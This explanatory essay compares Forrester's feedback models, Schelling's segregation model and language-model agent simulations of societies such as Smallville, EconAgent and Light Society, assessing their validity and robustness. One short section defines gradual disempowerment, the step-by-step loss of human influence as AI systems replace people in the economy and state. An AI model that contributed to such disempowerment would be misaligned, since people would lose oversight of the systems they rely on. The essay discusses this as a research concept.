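# Simulating society with language-model agents: can it succeed system dynamics and foresee human disempowerment?

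## What are feedback models, agent-based models and language-model simulations?

A social simulation is a computer model of how a group of people, such as the residents of a city, changes over time. Researchers build these models because they can rarely experiment on a real society. When a parliament passes a housing law, nobody sees what would have happened without it. In a simulation, researchers can try the law, then restart the model and try something else.

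In the 1950s Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began to describe companies, and later cities, with equations about totals, such as the numbers of houses, jobs and people arriving each year. His method is called system dynamics, and the models it produces are called feedback models. Around 1970 other modellers began to simulate individuals one at a time, each following a few written rules. These simulations are called rule-based agent models. Since 2023 researchers and companies have built simulations in which a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces each individual's decisions. Their developers hope these LLM-agent simulations will show how people might respond to a policy before anyone adopts it, which is what Forrester wanted from his equations.

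### Stocks, flows and loops

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which it fills or drains. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) calls stocks the memory of a system and says only flows can change them.

Take an invented city with 100,000 homes. Builders add 3,000 homes a year, and every year the city demolishes 2% of whatever stands, which amounts to an average life of 50 years. (Forrester used the same lifetime for the poorest housing in his own city model, without giving a source for it, as Ulak (2023), in *Diagrammatic Abstractions*, points out.) With H for the number of homes, the whole model is one line:

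H next year = H + 3,000 − 0.02 × H

In the first year the city gains 3,000 homes and loses 2,000, so the stock rises to 101,000. In the second year it loses 2,020, so the stock rises by only 980. Each gain is smaller than the last because a larger stock means more demolition. Growth stops at 150,000 homes, where 2% of the stock equals 3,000, and the stock gets halfway there in about 34 years. If the city had started with 200,000 homes, the stock would have fallen toward 150,000 under the same equation. This is a balancing loop, in which a change in the stock leads to effects that counteract it.

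In a reinforcing loop, a change causes more change in the same direction. Suppose that more homes bring more residents and more demand for building, so builders add 4% of the stock each year instead of a fixed 3,000 homes. After demolition, the city grows by 2% a year and doubles every 35 years without end. Real cities don't grow forever, so a sensible modeller adds a limit. If the land has room for 300,000 homes and the 4% shrinks in proportion as the land fills up, the city grows fast while it is small, slows as land runs short, and settles at 150,000 homes, where building has fallen to 2% and matches demolition. The reinforcing loop dominates early and the balancing loops dominate late, a shift that Ford gives as the typical cause of S-shaped growth.

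Suppose the government in the model builds an extra 1,000 homes a year. If each stands for 50 years on average, this would add 50,000 homes in the long run if nothing else changed. In the model, the total settles at about 189,600, a gain of 39,600. The public homes use up land, so private builders put up about 210 fewer homes a year than before, and about a fifth of the expected gain is lost. In system dynamics, this is called policy resistance. A worse case is a counterintuitive result, in which the system's own feedback produces the opposite of what policymakers expected.

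Every quantity in this example is a total or an average, and the equation contains only H, not individual tenants or landlords. Ford's glossary justifies such grouping when the lumped variable generates the same behaviour as the separate parts would. That standard is reasonable, but a modeller who has only the lumped variable cannot tell whether it is met.

### Forrester's city

Forrester turned to cities in 1968, when John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, came to MIT as a professor and the two began to discuss urban decline. *Urban Dynamics* (1969) presents the resulting feedback model of a city, which has nine stocks: three ages of business, three grades of housing and three classes of worker. Forrester used it to test four common remedies (jobs for the unemployed, training, federal money and low-cost housing) and found that they ranged from useless to harmful, even for the poor. In his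 account, cheap housing drew in more poor people than the city had jobs for and occupied land that employers could have used, until living standards fell far enough to stop the inflow. He recommended demolishing slum housing. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) argued more generally that people usually understand their own situation and their reasons for acting, but go wrong when they try to work out in their heads how many such actions will affect one another over time. He thought social systems mislead people in regular ways. The apparent cause of a problem is close to the symptom and is often just another symptom. People look in the wrong places for the few points where pressure would make a difference, and those who find one tend to push it the wrong way. A policy that helps for five or ten years usually does damage afterwards.

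Forrester built his models from what people in the system already knew about how they acted, and used a computer to trace the consequences, which people do badly. He did not estimate the models from statistics, and thought the shortage of data a minor problem. The results therefore depend heavily on the modeller's account of how people respond. In the city model, the number of poor newcomers depends on multipliers for housing, jobs, public spending, mobility and housing programmes, and Forrester chose the shape of each himself. Officials at the federal housing department distrusted the numbers. Even a reader who accepts the feedback loops may wonder how Forrester knew how many families a given amount of empty housing would attract.

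### Schelling's counters

Thomas Schelling, an economist then at Harvard, started from individuals. His *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) represents a population as counters of two colours on a board. On one board of 208 squares, he placed 138 counters at random and left the other squares empty. If fewer than half of a counter's neighbours on the eight surrounding squares shared its colour, it moved to the nearest empty square where at least half did. Schelling moved the counters by hand until the rule required no more moves.

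At the start, 53% of one colour's neighbours and 46% of the other's were of their own colour. By the end of one run, these shares had risen to about five-sixths and four-fifths, and the number of counters with no neighbours of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling moved the counters in a different order from the same starting board, the average counter ended up in a neighbourhood that was 90% its own colour.

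The rule did not require this segregation, since alternating colours, as on a chessboard, would also have satisfied it for every counter. The degree of segregation depended sharply on the share of like neighbours the rule required. When the share was about a third, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1. When it was half, the ratio was 4 to 1 or more. A feedback model could include this relationship as a curve only if the modeller already knew it, whereas Schelling got it by applying the rule.

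He also tried a rule under which each counter needed three neighbours of its own colour, however many it had of the other. The board separated almost as thoroughly, with just over 75% of neighbours sharing a colour. Nobody could have told from the finished boards alone which rule had produced which, and Schelling concluded that collective patterns usually do not permit inferences about individual motives. This is a problem for anyone who tests an agent model by checking that its overall pattern looks right. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) argues more generally that such models give sufficient explanations of a social pattern but never necessary ones, because several different mechanisms could have produced it.

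Larooij and Törnberg also criticise the segregation model for making separation look natural and leaving out structural racism and redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. This seems a fair criticism of how people have used the model, but it is less fair to Schelling's paper. He deliberately set aside organised discrimination and economic sorting, and wrote that his own subject might deserve only third place, after those two.

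### Language models as stand-ins for people

Rule-based agent models spread in the 1990s, as computers became common, and lost ground after 2010 to the analysis of large digital datasets. Larooij and Törnberg attribute part of the decline to the rules, which were "if-then" statements that modellers found plausible but often did not base on data or social theory. The resulting agents had no beliefs, memories or stories. More lifelike agents would have needed more rules, and each new rule would have added numbers that modellers had to guess.

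A large language model appeared to remove that work. It is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Because people wrote the training text, a likely continuation of a passage about a person in some situation is often something such a person might say or do.

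A modeller can use this by giving the language model a persona, a description of a person to act as. The persona might be a 58-year-old bus driver who rents a flat near the depot. If the modeller adds that her rent will go up by a tenth and asks what she does next, the model might reply that she asks for extra shifts, writes to the landlord or starts looking for somewhere cheaper. The modeller doesn't have to write a rule about rent, and could ask the same persona about a bus strike or a new clinic, whereas Schelling's counters could respond only to the colours around them. Larooij and Törnberg date the surge of interest to 2023, when researchers filled a small artificial world, similar to the computer game The Sims, with such characters and reported that they began to reproduce human-like social behaviour.

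With language-model agents, modellers no longer have to write the behaviour themselves, but they can no longer inspect how it is produced. Schelling told his readers that they could check his result in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a sheet of paper. Nobody can tell from a language model's billions of parameters why a simulated bus driver wrote to her landlord, and the model may give a different answer to the same question the next time.

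### Calibration, validity and robustness

Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output fits observed data. For the invented city, a modeller could take the 2% from demolition records. Validation means finding out how accurately a model represents the real system, for example by comparing the number of homes it predicted with a count made ten years later. A good fit does not by itself show that a model is accurate, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any data.

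*Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) distinguishes several kinds of validity. A model has operational validity if it is accurate enough for its stated purpose across the range of cases in which people will use it. By this standard, no model is valid in general. The housing equation might forecast the size of the housing stock over a decade well enough but be useless for predicting who will lose their home.

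A conclusion is robust if it holds when the modeller makes different reasonable design choices. In the invented city, the land limit of 300,000 homes was a guess. Raising it to 500,000 reduces the public programme's shortfall from about 10,400 of the promised 50,000 homes to about 7,300. Some of the benefit still disappears, so that conclusion is robust to the change, but the share lost falls from about a fifth to about 15%. System dynamics modellers test robustness with sensitivity analysis, which means changing a parameter or part of the model's structure and seeing how much the results change.

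### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them step by step, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that these systems serve human interests partly because they need human work and thought to run, so each replacement may weaken people's influence over them.

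The idea resembles what Forrester reported from troubled companies, where managers followed sensible policies in good faith and the policies together caused the decline. If the idea is right, a policy could deliver its promised benefits, such as cheaper public services, for years and still work against the people it was meant for. Foreseeing that with a simulation is much harder than forecasting a housing stock, because there is no past case to calibrate the simulation against.

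### Three senses of "successor"

Whether LLM-agent simulations can succeed feedback models depends on what "succeed" means. In the most ambitious sense, it means replacement, with a planner simulating a city's population instead of writing equations for the city. The simulation then has to get everything the equations covered right, including slow processes such as the ageing of buildings over fifty years. Buildings have no personas for a language model to simulate, so someone still has to write the stocks and flows for land, housing and tax revenue into the simulated world. Even a full replacement would therefore probably contain a small feedback model.

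A language model could supply the account of behaviour that feedback models lack, instead of replacing them. The stocks and flows would stay, but answers from many personas would replace the curves that Forrester drew from judgement, such as the one relating how easily families can find housing to how many move in. The personas would only need to respond, as a group, roughly as real families would under the conditions that the feedback model reaches. This requires less than replacing the feedback model would, and researchers can test parts of it against surveys and migration records.

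The last sense is a check, in which an analyst runs a feedback model and an LLM-agent simulation on the same policy and looks for the reason where they disagree. Neither has to be very accurate for this to be useful, but their errors have to differ, and it is not obvious that they would. A language model's training text includes a great deal of writing about cities and housing policy, quite possibly including Forrester's own and that of his critics. If the personas' answers come from the same assumptions the modeller wrote into the equations, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

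## How is a simulated society of language-model agents built and run?

A simulated society needs the same parts whatever its purpose. Each agent has a persona, a memory of what has happened to it, and a procedure that uses both to make decisions. The simulation also has an environment that records the effects of those decisions, a clock that sets when agents decide, and a readout that combines thousands of decisions into figures such as an unemployment rate. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists perception, memory, planning, action and learning as the components of a generic agent. In these simulations, learning mostly means that the memory grows while the language model stays the same.

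A language model continues the text it is given, called the prompt, and keeps no memory between calls. Anything an agent should take into account on a given day therefore has to be in that day's prompt. Most of the design work is choosing what to put there.

### Personas

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) invented 25 characters for Smallville, the artificial town behind that year's surge of interest in such simulations. One of them, John Lin, keeps the pharmacy. He lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music, and he thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The program received only one paragraph like this about each character, and it stored every phrase as one of the character's first memories.

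When a simulation addresses a policy question, its population should resemble the real one, so modellers base personas on real data instead of inventing them as they might for a game. *EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gave its simulated American households the age distribution of the 2018 population between 18 and 60, and wages that matched 2018 data. A language model then generated ten job titles for each tenth of the wage distribution, so a poorly paid agent might be a dog walker and a highly paid one a psychiatrist. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) turned 96,125 usable records of individual answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, into short descriptions that begin "You are".

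If a program draws age from one table and education from another, both distributions can be right while some of the personas are 18-year-olds with doctorates. To avoid this, the program in *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) draws each attribute based on those already drawn. It picks a persona's command of English after its first language and region, and a rule excludes native English speakers who know no English. Some researchers instead interview a real person at length and build the persona from the transcript, which takes far more work per agent.

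### Memory, reflection and plans

Smallville's characters make decisions using a memory stream, a growing list of short sentences. Each entry records when it was created and when the program last retrieved it. Most entries are observations, such as that the refrigerator is empty. The list soon becomes too long for a prompt, and summarising all of it produced bland answers when the researchers tried it. So for each decision, the program scores every memory and includes the highest-scoring ones that fit in the prompt.

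A memory's score is the sum of three numbers, each rescaled from 0 to 1. Recency falls by half a percent for every simulated hour since the memory was last retrieved. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the memory is created (it gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date). Relevance is how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation, which the program measures by converting both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them.

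Suppose the bus driver who rents near the depot has to answer her landlord's letter about the rent. Her memory stream holds her breakfast an hour ago (importance 1), the letter's arrival two hours ago (importance 7) and a quarrel with the landlord over a leak three weeks ago (importance 6). If their relevance measures are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, breakfast scores 1.00, the letter 2.99 and the quarrel 1.69. If the prompt has room for only two memories, it includes the letter and the quarrel, and the quarrel may affect her reply. But if recency counted double, breakfast would score 2.00 and replace the quarrel. Park and colleagues gave recency, importance and relevance equal weight, which is reasonable but is still a behavioural rule written by the modeller, of the kind that language models were supposed to make unnecessary.

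An agent that remembers only raw observations doesn't generalise. When the researchers asked one such agent, a student named Klaus, whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose a dormitory neighbour he saw often but barely knew. The program therefore adds conclusions, which Park and colleagues call reflections, to the agent's memory. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the language model reads the latest 100 memories and proposes three questions about them. The program retrieves the memories relevant to each question, and the language model draws conclusions from them, citing the entries it used. One conclusion was that Klaus is devoted to his research. With reflections in his memory stream, Klaus chose Maria, who also does research.

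Without a plan, an agent that chooses its next action from scratch every half hour will eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch is plausible at each of those times. To prevent this, the language model in Smallville first drafts the day in five to eight blocks, then divides these into hours and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. The program also stores the plan in the memory stream. At every time step, it prompts the model to decide whether anything the agent has just noticed calls for a change, and if so, the model rewrites the rest of the day's plan.

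The researchers drew the environment's map by hand, and a server tracks each agent's location and each object's state. The language model determines how some actions change objects. If an agent makes an espresso, the program prompts the model for the coffee machine's new state and records the output.

Park and colleagues gave one character the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and another a crush on a character named Klaus. Over two simulated days the invitation spread by word of mouth, and five characters turned up at the right place and time. The researchers also interviewed the agents and had 100 people rank the answers by believability, alongside answers from versions of the agents without parts of their memory and answers written by crowdworkers. Observation, reflection and planning each made the agents more believable. But the rankings don't measure how accurately the agents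 simulate real people. The evaluators judged the answers using a replay of the agent's life and its stored memories, and there was no real town to compare the simulation with.

### One household, one month

EconAgent simulates 100 households for 240 months with a version of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Li and colleagues print the whole prompt for one of them, Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York, in February of the simulated year 2001. The prompt includes his expected wage for the month ($84,144.58) and his spending, tax and rebate from the month before. It also includes the tax brackets, the price of essential goods ($135.82 a unit), his savings ($12,456.42) and the interest rate (3%). The model has to answer with two numbers between 0 and 1, his willingness to work this month and the share of his savings and income that he will spend on essential goods.

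His January tax bill of $28,216.98 corresponds to a wage of about $84,148 under the tax brackets listed in the prompt. After tax and rebate he had $62,282, and he spent exactly 80% of it. The prompt attributes a fall of about $3 in his wage to "the deflation of the labor market".

Suppose the language model answers 0.9 for work and 0.8 for spending. The program draws a random number to decide whether he works, with a 90% chance that he does. If he works, he earns the wage, and the program deducts $28,216 in tax. It divides all tax revenue equally among the households. If his rebate is the same as in January, he now has $74,737 and tries to spend $59,789, enough for about 440 units. His month of work adds 168 units to the goods in stock. Households buy in random order until they have what they want or the goods run out.

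The program then compares total demand with supply. If households want 15,120 units and 16,800 are available, demand is 10% below supply, so the price falls by a random amount of up to 1% and wages by up to 0.5%. If demand exceeds supply, both rise by the same rule. Once a year the program resets the interest rate with the Taylor rule, a standard macroeconomic formula. It starts from 3%, adds half of any inflation above 2% and subtracts half of any unemployment above 4%, with a floor at zero. The new figures go into the March prompt, along with the previous month's exchange. Every three months, the language model writes a reflection on the state of the economy, which the program includes in later prompts.

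In Forrester's terms, savings and unsold goods are stocks, and production and purchases are the flows that change them. One feedback loop runs entirely in code. When goods pile up, the price falls, the same money buys more, and the pile shrinks. Another loop passes through the language model. Unsold goods lower wages, the next prompt mentions deflation, the language model may answer with a smaller spending share, and more goods stay unsold. The coded half of this loop can be read directly, but the modellers have to run GPT-3.5 to find out how strongly it reacts to the word "deflation". They can influence its reactions through their wording. For example, a household that chose not to work last month reads that it "became unemployed", a phrase that Li and colleagues included partly because it makes the household more inclined to work.

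EconAgent resembles a small feedback model that uses language-model calls instead of curves for human behaviour and keeps a separate account for each household. Its equations for prices, wages and taxes carry each month's results into the next, so an error in them would build up over 240 months even if the households behaved realistically.

Li and colleagues compared EconAgent with two older sets of hand-written rules, a mixture of both, and agents trained by trial and error. After the third year, inflation stayed between −5% and 5% with EconAgent but swung much more widely with the others, sometimes past 20%. EconAgent's unemployment was generally between 2% and 12%. They also looked for two regularities found in real economic data. The first is the Phillips curve, in which wages rise more slowly when unemployment is high. EconAgent's yearly figures showed this with a correlation of −0.62,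 whereas with the rule-based agents wages rose faster when unemployment was high. The second is Okun's law, in which output growth falls when unemployment rises, and EconAgent showed it with a correlation of −0.92.

Other researchers have since re-examined these patterns, but one of them, Okun's law, follows directly from EconAgent's equations. Output is 168 units for each household that works, and unemployment is the share of households that don't. Real output therefore has to fall whenever unemployment rises, whatever the households are like, so reproducing Okun's law is not evidence about the language model.

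The Phillips curve is better evidence. Fewer goods are made when fewer households work, and the coded rule raises wages when goods are short, which is probably why the rule-based agents produced wages that rose with unemployment. For wages to fall as unemployment rises, households have to cut their spending by more than output falls. The GPT-3.5 households apparently did so, since they spent a significantly smaller share of their money in the year with the highest unemployment than in the year with the lowest. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the older rules, which came from simulations with employers. EconAgent has no employers, so Li and colleagues had to write the rule-based agents' decision to work themselves.

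### Policy experiments

A policy experiment compares two runs that start with the same households and savings, but only one includes the policy. The difference between their outcomes is the policy's estimated effect. A single pair is not enough, because chance affects many steps, such as whether a household with a work score of 0.9 actually works or which word the language model picks next. Modellers therefore repeat the pair with several seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's sequence of random numbers.

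Suppose a simulation without a training programme ends with unemployment at 5.1%, 6.0%, 4.8%, 5.5% and 5.6% under five random seeds. With the programme, the same seeds give 4.7%, 5.5%, 4.5%, 5.0% and 5.3%. The programme lowers unemployment under every seed, by 0.4 points on average. But someone who ran the simulation only twice, without the programme under the third seed and with it under the second, would conclude that it raised unemployment by 0.7 points.

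Pairing runs by random seed works less well with language models than with Schelling's counters. The seed often doesn't control the language model's randomness, and once one agent says something different, the two runs diverge. For this reason, Park and colleagues interviewed all versions of their agents at the end of a single run. If they had rerun the town for each version, the towns would have diverged too far to compare.

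EconAgent tested one intervention. From March 2020 of the simulated calendar, every prompt included a sentence stating that the federal government had declared a national emergency because of COVID-19. Unemployment surged compared with the run without the sentence, as it had in reality, although the numbers did not match. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation has no employers and so no one can lose a job. Unemployment is the share of households that decline to work, so the surge means that GPT-3.5 declined work more often when the sentence was in the prompt, whereas in 2020 employers laid people off. GPT-3.5's training text also very probably described what happened to employment that spring.

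To simulate a tax change, the modeller would instead alter the rates in the code and list the new brackets in the prompts, and the households would have to respond to those numbers. Planners usually care about this kind of case, but Li and colleagues concede that EconAgent still needs more realistic responses to subtle policy changes.

### From a hundred agents to a billion

One 20-year run of EconAgent took two hours and cost about $30, or about 30 cents per household. At that price, a run would cost $300,000 with a million households and $300 million with a billion. OASIS, a 2024 simulator of online social interaction, reached a million agents. Guan and colleagues say that many studies with up to a million agents needed dozens of graphics processors and weeks of computing.

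Developers have reduced the computing time that simulations need in several ways. An event queue lists upcoming events in time order, so the program calls on only the agents whom the next event concerns, instead of asking every agent at every step whether anything has changed. The program sends events that happen at the same simulated moment to the language model as a batch, which uses the processors more efficiently. If two agents would receive the same prompt, the program can reuse the first answer. Modellers can make such repeats common by giving many agents the same profile, or archetype. They can also train a small model to imitate the large one.

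These methods make the size of a simulated population hard to interpret. Light Society (Guan and colleagues) simulates a billion people, MatrAIx has 8.3 billion personas, and *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers 500 million household personas. In each case, a model produced far fewer decisions than that.

| System | Stated population | What a model decided | How agents affect one another |
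|---|---|---|---|
| EconAgent (Li and colleagues) | 100 households | 24,000 monthly decisions per run | Through shared prices, wages and taxes |
| Light Society (Guan and colleagues) | 1 billion people | About 400,000 language-model answers per topic | Through a fixed network of influencers and followers |
| MatrAIx (Li and colleagues) | 8.3 billion persona records | 18,189 trials | Not at all |
| S²-MAS (Li and colleagues) | 500 million household personas | 24 million choices by 12 million households | Not at all |

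Light Society's largest run simulates how a billion agents change their opinions, for example on whether AI will cause mass unemployment. A fifth of the agents are influencers. In each of 100 rounds, 1% of the influencers contact all their followers, who may change their minds. Guan and colleagues gave the agents only 10,000 different profiles, so about 100,000 agents share each one. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to simulate about 400,000 encounters per topic and trained a small neural network on the results. They then computed a table of the network's answers for all 900 million combinations of two profiles and two opinions, of which Gemini had simulated at most one in 2,250. During the run, the program only looked up answers in this table.

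The accuracy that Guan and colleagues report measures the small network's agreement with Gemini, not with people. They tried five kinds of small model. On a scale where 1 is perfect (the macro F1 score, which counts each of the three opinions equally), all five scored 0.84 to 0.85 for a statement about a city on Mars and 0.75 to 0.77 for one about unemployment. Even models with good scores could differ from Gemini in the share of encounters that changed someone's mind. On unemployment, this gap was 8.6 percentage points for the best-scoring version of the network they chose and 19.4 points for another kind of model. They therefore considered the gap as well as the score when choosing the version for the large run. In a test with 10,000 agents, opinions followed similar curves whether Gemini or the small network made the decisions.

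Five runs of the billion-agent simulation with different seeds differed by less than 0.01%. In a smaller run with a fixed seed, where Gemini decided half the encounters live, the variation was still at most 0.34%. A larger population averages out chance, but it doesn't correct the model's biases. If Gemini overestimates how easily people change their minds, a billion agents will consistently repeat that error. Guan and colleagues describe the outputs as hypotheses to test, not as evidence about real societies.

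MatrAIx tests products such as chatbots and websites on varied simulated users. It is hardly a simulated society, because each trial gives one persona one task and trials share no information, so agents cannot affect one another. Its 8.3 billion personas are records in a database, and Li and colleagues ran roughly one trial for every 456,000 of them. Their main accuracy figure comes from 400 separate trials, in which they assigned each persona a trait or its opposite and a language model judged whether the behaviour fitted. It did in 366 trials (91.5%). This shows that the agents usually follow their descriptions, which any use of personas requires, but the test did not involve real people with those traits. Li and colleagues say that human studies are still needed before anyone applies the results to real populations.

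S²-MAS produced far more decisions than the other systems because its developers replaced the large language model with a small one. They trained it on 2.9 million examples from household surveys to choose among listed options without writing text. They drew 12 million households from the 500 million and asked each twice whether to put off a purchase, borrow half its price or borrow all of it. The purchase and the credit limit were both 20,000 yuan in one condition and 30,000 in the other. Fourteen graphics processors handled the 24 million choices in just under four hours, at about 1,670 a second, compared with roughly three a second in EconAgent. A coded ledger then calculated each household's cash and debt for twelve months, so the 288 million monthly records that Li and colleagues report follow from one decision per household in each condition.

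The larger limit raised average spending over the year by 2,887 yuan, and the share of households that defaulted rose by 1.7 percentage points. The interest rate stayed at 5% however many households borrowed, so the experiment leaves out the market response that a feedback model would include. Some of the behaviour is also hard to believe. All 2.4 million households whose decision maker was 65 or older put off the purchase in both conditions. In a smaller trial of the same task, the larger limit raised spending by 17,148 yuan when the questions were in English, the language used in the large run, and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese.

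S²-MAS is the only one of these large systems whose developers tested its decisions against the recorded answers of real people. On survey answers kept out of training, its small model was right 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for always guessing the most common answer to each question. The gap is wider on a measure that gives rare answers equal weight, where the small model scored 38.4 out of 100 and guessing the most common answer scored 32.2. On 14,441 of these answers, the small model was right 74.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, 69.3%. On a sample of 20,000 answers, the small model was right 74.4% of the time with the right person's description, 71.2% with none and 69.6% with somebody else's, so the personas carried some information.

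Li and colleagues also used a larger model from the same family to forecast what 1,060 real households spent in a year. Its average error was 3.4% smaller than that of a formula for perfectly rational households, and its average forecast was 19.7% below the households' actual spending.

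## What do language-model agents add, and when would a feedback model do as well?

Some system dynamics modellers have started using language-model agents, because the agents might supply the response curves that Forrester drew from judgement. In *Generative agent-based modeling*, a tutorial for the journal *System Dynamics Review*, Ghaffarzadegan, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) simulate an office whose workers wear blue or green shirts. ChatGPT produces each worker's choice, and an ordinary program handles the interactions between workers. If workers like to fit in, each additional blue shirt makes blue a little more likely next time, and this reinforcing loop may make one colour the office norm. They kept the model simple for teaching, ran it under a wide range of scenarios and tested how sensitive the results were to changes in the prompt.

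A feedback model can represent such an office with one equation. De Marzo, Castellano and García showed language models the opinions of their peers and found that a single number described how strongly a model followed the majority. Let m be blue's lead, so that m is 0.2 when 60% of the office wears blue and 40% green. The chance that an agent chooses blue is then ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)], where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1 and β is the pull of the majority. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, measured a β of about 1.9 for DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. (Itkin is an independent researcher and the only author of this preprint, so his results call for more caution than those of an established group.)

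If the office workers followed this rule and 60% wore blue on Monday, the equation would give 68% on Tuesday, 80% on Wednesday and 91% on Thursday, and would settle at about 97%. With a β of 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1, the same 60% would shrink back toward an even split. In this version of the office, the language model provides the value of β, and the equation computes everything else.

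De Marzo and colleagues also reported that some language models stop reaching agreement when the group gets too large, which the equation leaves out. For Meta's Llama-3-70B, this happened at about 50 agents. Itkin traced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o to how the model reads its prompt, which lists the peers' opinions one by one. GPT-4o misjudges a narrow majority when the list is long. When he added the totals to the prompt, the model's pull toward the majority no longer weakened as the group grew. Office workers don't decide what to wear by reading a list of a thousand colleagues' shirts, so a planner who applied the limit to an office would be mistaking a limitation of language models for one of people.

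### Staying at home in Dewberry Hollow

The same group had already built a larger example. In *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents*, Williams, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues (2023) simulated an invented town, Dewberry Hollow, and used GPT-3.5 to decide each day whether each resident stayed at home. The prompt includes the resident's name, age, personality traits and need to earn money. In some experiments it also includes how the resident feels and a newspaper report of the share of the town that caught the virus the day before. The researchers gave the virus an invented name, Catasat, so that the language model's associations with a real disease would not affect its answers.

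Ordinary code does the rest. In the first experiments, a resident who goes out meets five others a day, and an infected person passes on the virus in a tenth of meetings with people who can still catch it. An infection lasts six days, so early in the epidemic each case leads to about 5 × 0.1 × 6 = 3 more. Infected residents feel normal for two days, then have a light cough, two days of fever and another cough.

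Williams and colleagues ran three versions of the town with 100 residents, ten times each. When the prompts contained no health information, the epidemic had a single peak and continued until almost everyone had caught the virus. When the prompts described symptoms, many sick residents stayed home and the peak was lower. The newspaper report also kept healthy residents home as cases rose. Fewer people caught the virus in total, but the epidemic lasted twice as long and sometimes came in several waves. In a town of 1,000, the most infectious version of the virus produced one wave and the two milder versions produced several.

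Language-model agents can start avoiding each other when they read about an outbreak, without anyone writing a rule for it. This is the best case for using them, because epidemic modellers have struggled to represent this behaviour. Williams and colleagues point out that there is no validated general theory of how people change their habits in response to a disease, so many models leave the change out or use past mobility data.

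But a feedback model could produce these waves without a language model. As cases rise, more people stay home, so cases fall and people go out again. The newspaper's count includes only residents on their fourth day of infection, so the town always reacts late. A balancing loop with a delay tends to overshoot, and system dynamics modellers routinely explain cycles this way. Williams and colleagues wrote both the loop and the delay into the code, and GPT-3.5 determined only how strongly residents reacted. The share of residents going to work fell roughly exponentially as reported cases rose, which is the kind of curve Forrester would have drawn himself.

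The language model's responses also look less sensible in detail than in outline. Williams and colleagues fitted a regression to more than 66,000 daily decisions. Residents with a cough were far more likely to stay at home than those who felt normal. But in all four versions of the regression, residents with a fever and a cough were, if anything, slightly less likely to stay at home than those with only a light cough. They also conclude that elderly residents stayed at home more, although the estimated effect of age is indistinguishable from zero and no resident was older than 64.

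A run with 100 residents took about two hours, and a run with 1,000 took about 80 hours. The group's later work, including *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) and a dissertation also titled *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), examines how much the results depend on the prompt and the choice of language model.

### Does it matter who meets whom?

The residents of Dewberry Hollow meet at random. *Crowd* (2024), a software framework for simulating social networks, includes a version of the same epidemic in which agents meet only their neighbours in a network. An agent model can represent such a network person by person, which is a common reason to prefer it to equations.

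Rahmandad and Sterman (2008), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, measured how much difference this detail makes, long before language models could simulate people. They started from the standard epidemic equations, which divide a population into those who can catch the disease, those who have caught it but are not yet ill, those who are ill, and those who have recovered or died. The equations assume that everyone in a group is alike and equally likely to meet anyone. Suppose a town of 100 has 10 infectious people and 90 who can catch the disease. If each person has five contacts a day and each contact between an infectious person and someone who can catch the disease has a one-in-ten chance of passing it on, the equations give 5 × 0.1 × 10 × 0.9 = 4.5 new cases a day.

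Rahmandad and Sterman then built an agent model with the same parameters and ran it on five kinds of network. In one, everyone had contact with everyone, and in another the links were random. In a lattice, people had contact only with those near them. A "small world" network had mostly local links and a few long ones, and in a "scale-free" network a few people had a great many contacts. They ran the model on each network with identical people and again with people who differed.

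Compared with the equations, the disease spread more slowly among agents in tightly clustered networks, presumably because many of a sick person's contacts had already caught it from one another. Differences between people made it spread faster at first but reduced the total number of cases, because the best-connected people caught it early, spread it quickly and then stopped being infectious. In some agent runs, the disease also died out by chance before an epidemic began, which deterministic equations cannot reproduce.

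But the equations often differed less from the average agent run than the agent runs differed from one another. A health official faces a single epidemic, shaped partly by chance, and usually doesn't know how infectious the disease is. Given that uncertainty, a better map of contacts may add little to a forecast of the number of cases.

Predicting the effects of policy is harder for a feedback model. Rahmandad and Sterman treated each agent run as a real outbreak and fitted the equations to it, as epidemiologists do when a new disease appears. On average the fit was close on every network. But for clustered networks and populations whose members differed, the fitted parameters were biased, and a close fit didn't guarantee that the equations and the agents would respond alike to an intervention. An older result by Anderson and May, which they cite, shows one reason. If some people spread a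 disease more readily than others, random vaccination has to reach a larger share of the population to stop an epidemic than if everyone were alike, while vaccinating the likeliest spreaders can stop it with a smaller share. Equations with only one kind of person cannot distinguish the two programmes.

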